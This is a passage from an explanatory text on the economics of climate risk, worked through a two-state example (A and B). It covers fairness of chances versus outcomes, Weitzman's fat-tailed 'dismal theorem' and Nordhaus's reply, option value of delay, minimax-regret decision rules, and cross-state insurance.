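The risk also weakens B's bargaining position. With η at 1 and pure time preference (δ) at 0.5%, acting is worth about $108 billion today to B, up from $71 billion when the damage was certain. It is worth about $14 billion to A in both cases. B would now pay the whole cost itself rather than wait.

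All of this assumes a century of growth. People in B would have about $9,900 each after the disaster, more than they earn today. Without growth, $5,000 billion of damage would be nearly three times B's yearly income.

### Fair chances and fair results

A and B face the same 10% chance of disaster, so in one sense they share the risk equally. Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or their outcomes.

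The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard example in 1967. In Fleurbaey's version (*Assessing risky social situations*, 2009), someone can give a prize worth 4 units of wellbeing to Ann, or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with nothing. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

Diamond was criticising a theorem by John Harsanyi. It shows that if society follows the usual rules of rational choice under risk and respects what is in each person's interest, it must judge outcomes by adding up people's wellbeing. One of those rules, the independence axiom, implies that if giving the prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, letting a coin decide is as good too. Total wellbeing is 4 with or without the coin. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Harsanyi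 answered in 1975 that people who act for society must meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen replied that a higher standard need not include this axiom. The 2023 paper suggests that acting for others calls for more caution about risk than people show when acting for themselves, which would favour protecting B.

John Broome's solution still adds up people's wellbeing. If having had a fair chance is good for Bob, it counts as part of his wellbeing, so the coin toss produces a higher total.

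Chances alone are a poor guide, though, when the results will certainly be unequal. Fleurbaey imagines a climate change that will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Suppose two regions each have 10 units of wellbeing, and the change will leave one with 16 and the other with 5. If both scenarios are equally likely, each region's expected wellbeing is 10.5. The change therefore passes a test based on chances, even though one region is certain to lose half of what it has now.

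Fleurbaey's method avoids this by working in two steps:

1. For each scenario, find the equal level of wellbeing that would be as good as the unequal result. The answer depends on how much inequality matters. One possible formula takes the square root of 16 × 5, which is about 8.9.
2. Average these levels across the scenarios. Here both are 8.9, which is below 10, so the change is bad.

If both regions instead had the same outcome, with an equal chance of 16 each or 5 each, the average would be 10.5. That gamble would be acceptable under the method, and every person would also accept it for themselves.

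Many people feel that a disaster striking everyone at once is especially bad. Fleurbaey replies that this feeling comes from worry about later generations, whom the calculation should already include, and that avoiding shared disasters means concentrating risk on a few people. Awkwardly, the method cannot be used to judge one group separately from the rest, so planners choosing for present and future people would also have to consider how well off the dead were.

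B has a complaint on either test. Its people face the same odds of disaster as A's but have far more to lose, and if the disaster happens they end up much worse off.

### When unlikely disasters dominate the sum

Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation. This depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. It falls slowly in a fat-tailed distribution, but in a thin-tailed one, such as the bell curve, it falls so fast that extreme cases hardly matter. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares the two kinds of distribution for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

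| Eventual warming | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| More than 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| More than 10°C | Less than one in a million | 1.4% |

The figures rest on the IPCC's 2007 assessment, and the IPCC has since narrowed its range. The contrast between the columns still matters because evidence about ordinary warming fits both equally well. Weitzman also noted that a well-known economic model of the time, extended to 10°C of warming, put the loss at only 19% of world output. A loss of that size after 200 years would be equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2%. The model's damage formula was not designed for temperatures that high.

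Weitzman first presented what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from limited data, and allowing for the chance that it is wider than it looks fattens the tail. If people are averse to risk, the expected benefit of having a little more to live on in the future can then be infinite.

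As a simplified example, suppose there is a 1% chance that income falls by half, and that each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. The last three columns of the table show how much each case adds to the expected loss of wellbeing, as a percentage of normal income.

| Income falls to | Chance | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| A quarter | 0.25% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
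| An eighth | 0.06% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| A sixteenth | 0.016% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 21.3 |

With an η of 2, each worse case adds less than the one before, and the total approaches about 2.7. With an η of 3, each further case adds about 2, so the total grows without limit. With an η of 4, each further case adds more than the one before.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very high. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he also thought the theorem's treatment of ruin absurd, because a society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. The theorem also does not include policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to choose one policy over another.

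Nordhaus estimated how fat real tails are from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His results imply that the sum would fail to converge only if η were above about 5. For falls of more than 70%, the threshold drops to about 3.4, with a wide margin of error. This is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests, because Dasgupta proposed an η of 2 to 3 or more. The data also come from a world in which most countries were doing well when one collapsed.

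Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods that Nordhaus examined. Falls this large were far less common in an earlier study of 24 relatively developed countries, mainly because his larger sample includes poor countries.

Weitzman accepted that the infinite answer should not be taken literally and set a floor below which income cannot fall. The floor depends on what a society would pay to avoid its own end. With an η of 2, a society that values its survival at 100 years of income has a floor at about 1% of normal income, and one that values it at 1,000 years has a floor at 0.1%. A and B's officials can then get a finite total, but it depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. At an η of 1, the risk makes B's expected loss 1.5 times what it was with certain damage, and at an η of 3 it makes it 4.5 times. The UK's lower discount rate for social-insurance projects makes some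 allowance for this risk, but a fixed reduction cannot reflect how much worse the risk is for B than for A.

### Keeping options open

A and B might learn more before they have to decide. Suppose scientists will know in 20 years whether the disaster is coming. If the states act now, they spend $78 billion to avoid expected damage worth $83 billion, a gain of about $5 billion. If they wait, there is a 90% chance that they never pay anything and a 10% chance that they pay $78 billion in 20 years, an expected cost of $5 billion when discounted to today. Waiting therefore gains about $78 billion ($83 billion minus $5 billion). The extra $73 billion is its option value, the benefit of deciding later with better information.

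That figure depends on the project working just as well in 20 years. Some delays are irreversible, so waiting can remove one option while preserving another. In expected dollars, acting now is better only if a 20-year delay cuts the project's chance of success below 12%. With B's risk aversion included (η = 1), that threshold rises to 40%.

Waiting to see what happens is much riskier with carbon dioxide than with sulphur dioxide, which clears from the air quickly. Weitzman cites calculations that about 70% of the rise in carbon dioxide above the pre-industrial level would remain a century after all emissions stopped, and 40% after a thousand years. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate responds slowly, while early action is best when learning is slow and a tipping point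 may be close. It reports that, with realistic figures for the climate, irreversibility usually outweighs the value of learning.

A smaller step is sometimes better than both options. If delay would otherwise make the project impossible, but spending $10 billion now would guarantee that it still worked in 20 years, A and B would gain about $68 billion by spending it.

The benefits and dangers of waiting tend to fall on different people. If the states split the cost in proportion to income, waiting gives A a 90% chance of saving $60 billion, while B bears most of the damage if the delay turns out to be fatal. A may sincerely want more research, but B has reason to ask who will pay for the damage if that research comes too late.

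### Choosing without agreed probabilities

These calculations need a probability, and negotiators may not agree on one. Minimax regret is a rule for such cases. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

It can also handle a dispute about the discount rate. The table again uses the certain $600 billion of damage, but A and B now disagree about the right rate.

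| Discount rate | Value today of the damage avoided | Regret if they act | Regret if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $222 billion | None | $144 billion |
| 2% | $83 billion | None | $5 billion |
| 3% | $31 billion | $47 billion | None |
| 7% | $0.7 billion | $77 billion | None |
| **Largest regret** | | **$77 billion** | **$144 billion** |

The rule selects acting. It doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each rate is to be right, but the result depends on which rates someone chose to list. If the lowest rate listed were 1.5%, the largest regret from waiting would be $57 billion, and the rule would select waiting.

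In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad applied the rule to climate policy with six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. They found the best path of emission cuts for each of the 42 combinations, then calculated how much each path would lose if a different combination were correct. Under all nine sets of assumptions about costs and damage, the rule led to a path designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, warming on that path peaked below 2°C even in the most sensitive climate model.

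The rule tends to favour low discount rates because one of the two possible mistakes is much larger than the other. In one example, doing nothing costs 42% of the present value of future world output at a 1% rate, compared with 3.5% under the best policy. At a 5% rate, the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry using a much larger set of models. They tested policies against 100 versions of a climate-economy model. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy that is best if all 100 versions are equally likely. The largest regrets came from versions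 in which warming slows economic growth for good, so the result depends on treating those versions as plausible. The study also leaves out the benefit of waiting to learn more.

*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) criticises the American debate on climate policy as unproductive. The National Academies' 2025 report describes the harm from warming without discussing the cost of cutting emissions, while the Department of Energy's report from the same year stresses the cost and plays down the harm. Manski thinks both sides claim more certainty than they have, and could talk more productively if they compared costs and benefits openly and admitted what they do not know. He lists minimax regret among the rules that researchers use when nobody can credibly assign probabilities. DeCanio and colleagues had already suggested that people with opposed values might accept this rule because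 it limits how badly any of them can lose.

Someone who thinks 7% is the right rate may doubt that the rule is neutral. In the table, the regret from acting cannot exceed the $78 billion cost, while the regret from waiting rises towards $522 billion as the lowest rate on the list approaches zero. People who favor low rates therefore have more influence over the result.

Manski acknowledges a bigger gap for A and B in the 2022 calculation, which measured welfare by total world output and ignored how wellbeing is spread among people. If the states split the cost in proportion to income, A would have no regret from waiting at any rate in the table, while B's regret could be $167 billion. Negotiators who use the rule should calculate regret for each state separately.

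### What to ask about each option

| | Act now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Whoever pays, if the disaster was never coming | People in B, who could lose 63% of their income |
| Who can insure? | Both states, since $78 billion is 1% of their joint yearly income | A can insure B, but only in part |
| Who can reverse course? | Nobody, once they have spent the money | Both states, unless the delay proves fatal |
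| Who compensates if it goes badly? | Nobody, unless the agreement says so | A's future taxpayers, if the agreement binds them |

Insurance works best when disasters strike in different places at different times. Caribbean governments have pooled some of their hurricane risk since 2007, because one storm rarely hits all of them. Nobody can hedge against a threat to the whole world, or "short the planet" as Weitzman puts it, because no one outside it would be left to pay.

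A can still partly insure B, because the disaster would hurt A much less. For example, A could promise to pay B $1,000 billion if the disaster happens, and B could promise to pay A a fixed sum in 100 years if it doesn't. With η at 1, both states expect to be better off if that sum is anywhere between about $118 billion and $253 billion. Even with this contract, B would still bear most of its loss.

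It would be hard to get people in 2126 to honour a promise by A to compensate B. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union paid no compensation to the countries where fallout landed, and governments such as Britain's compensated their own farmers. B could ask A to put the money aside in advance. At a 2% return, A would need to set aside $138 billion today to have $1,000 billion in a century. That is more than the whole project costs, and the $1,000 billion would cover only a fifth of B's loss.
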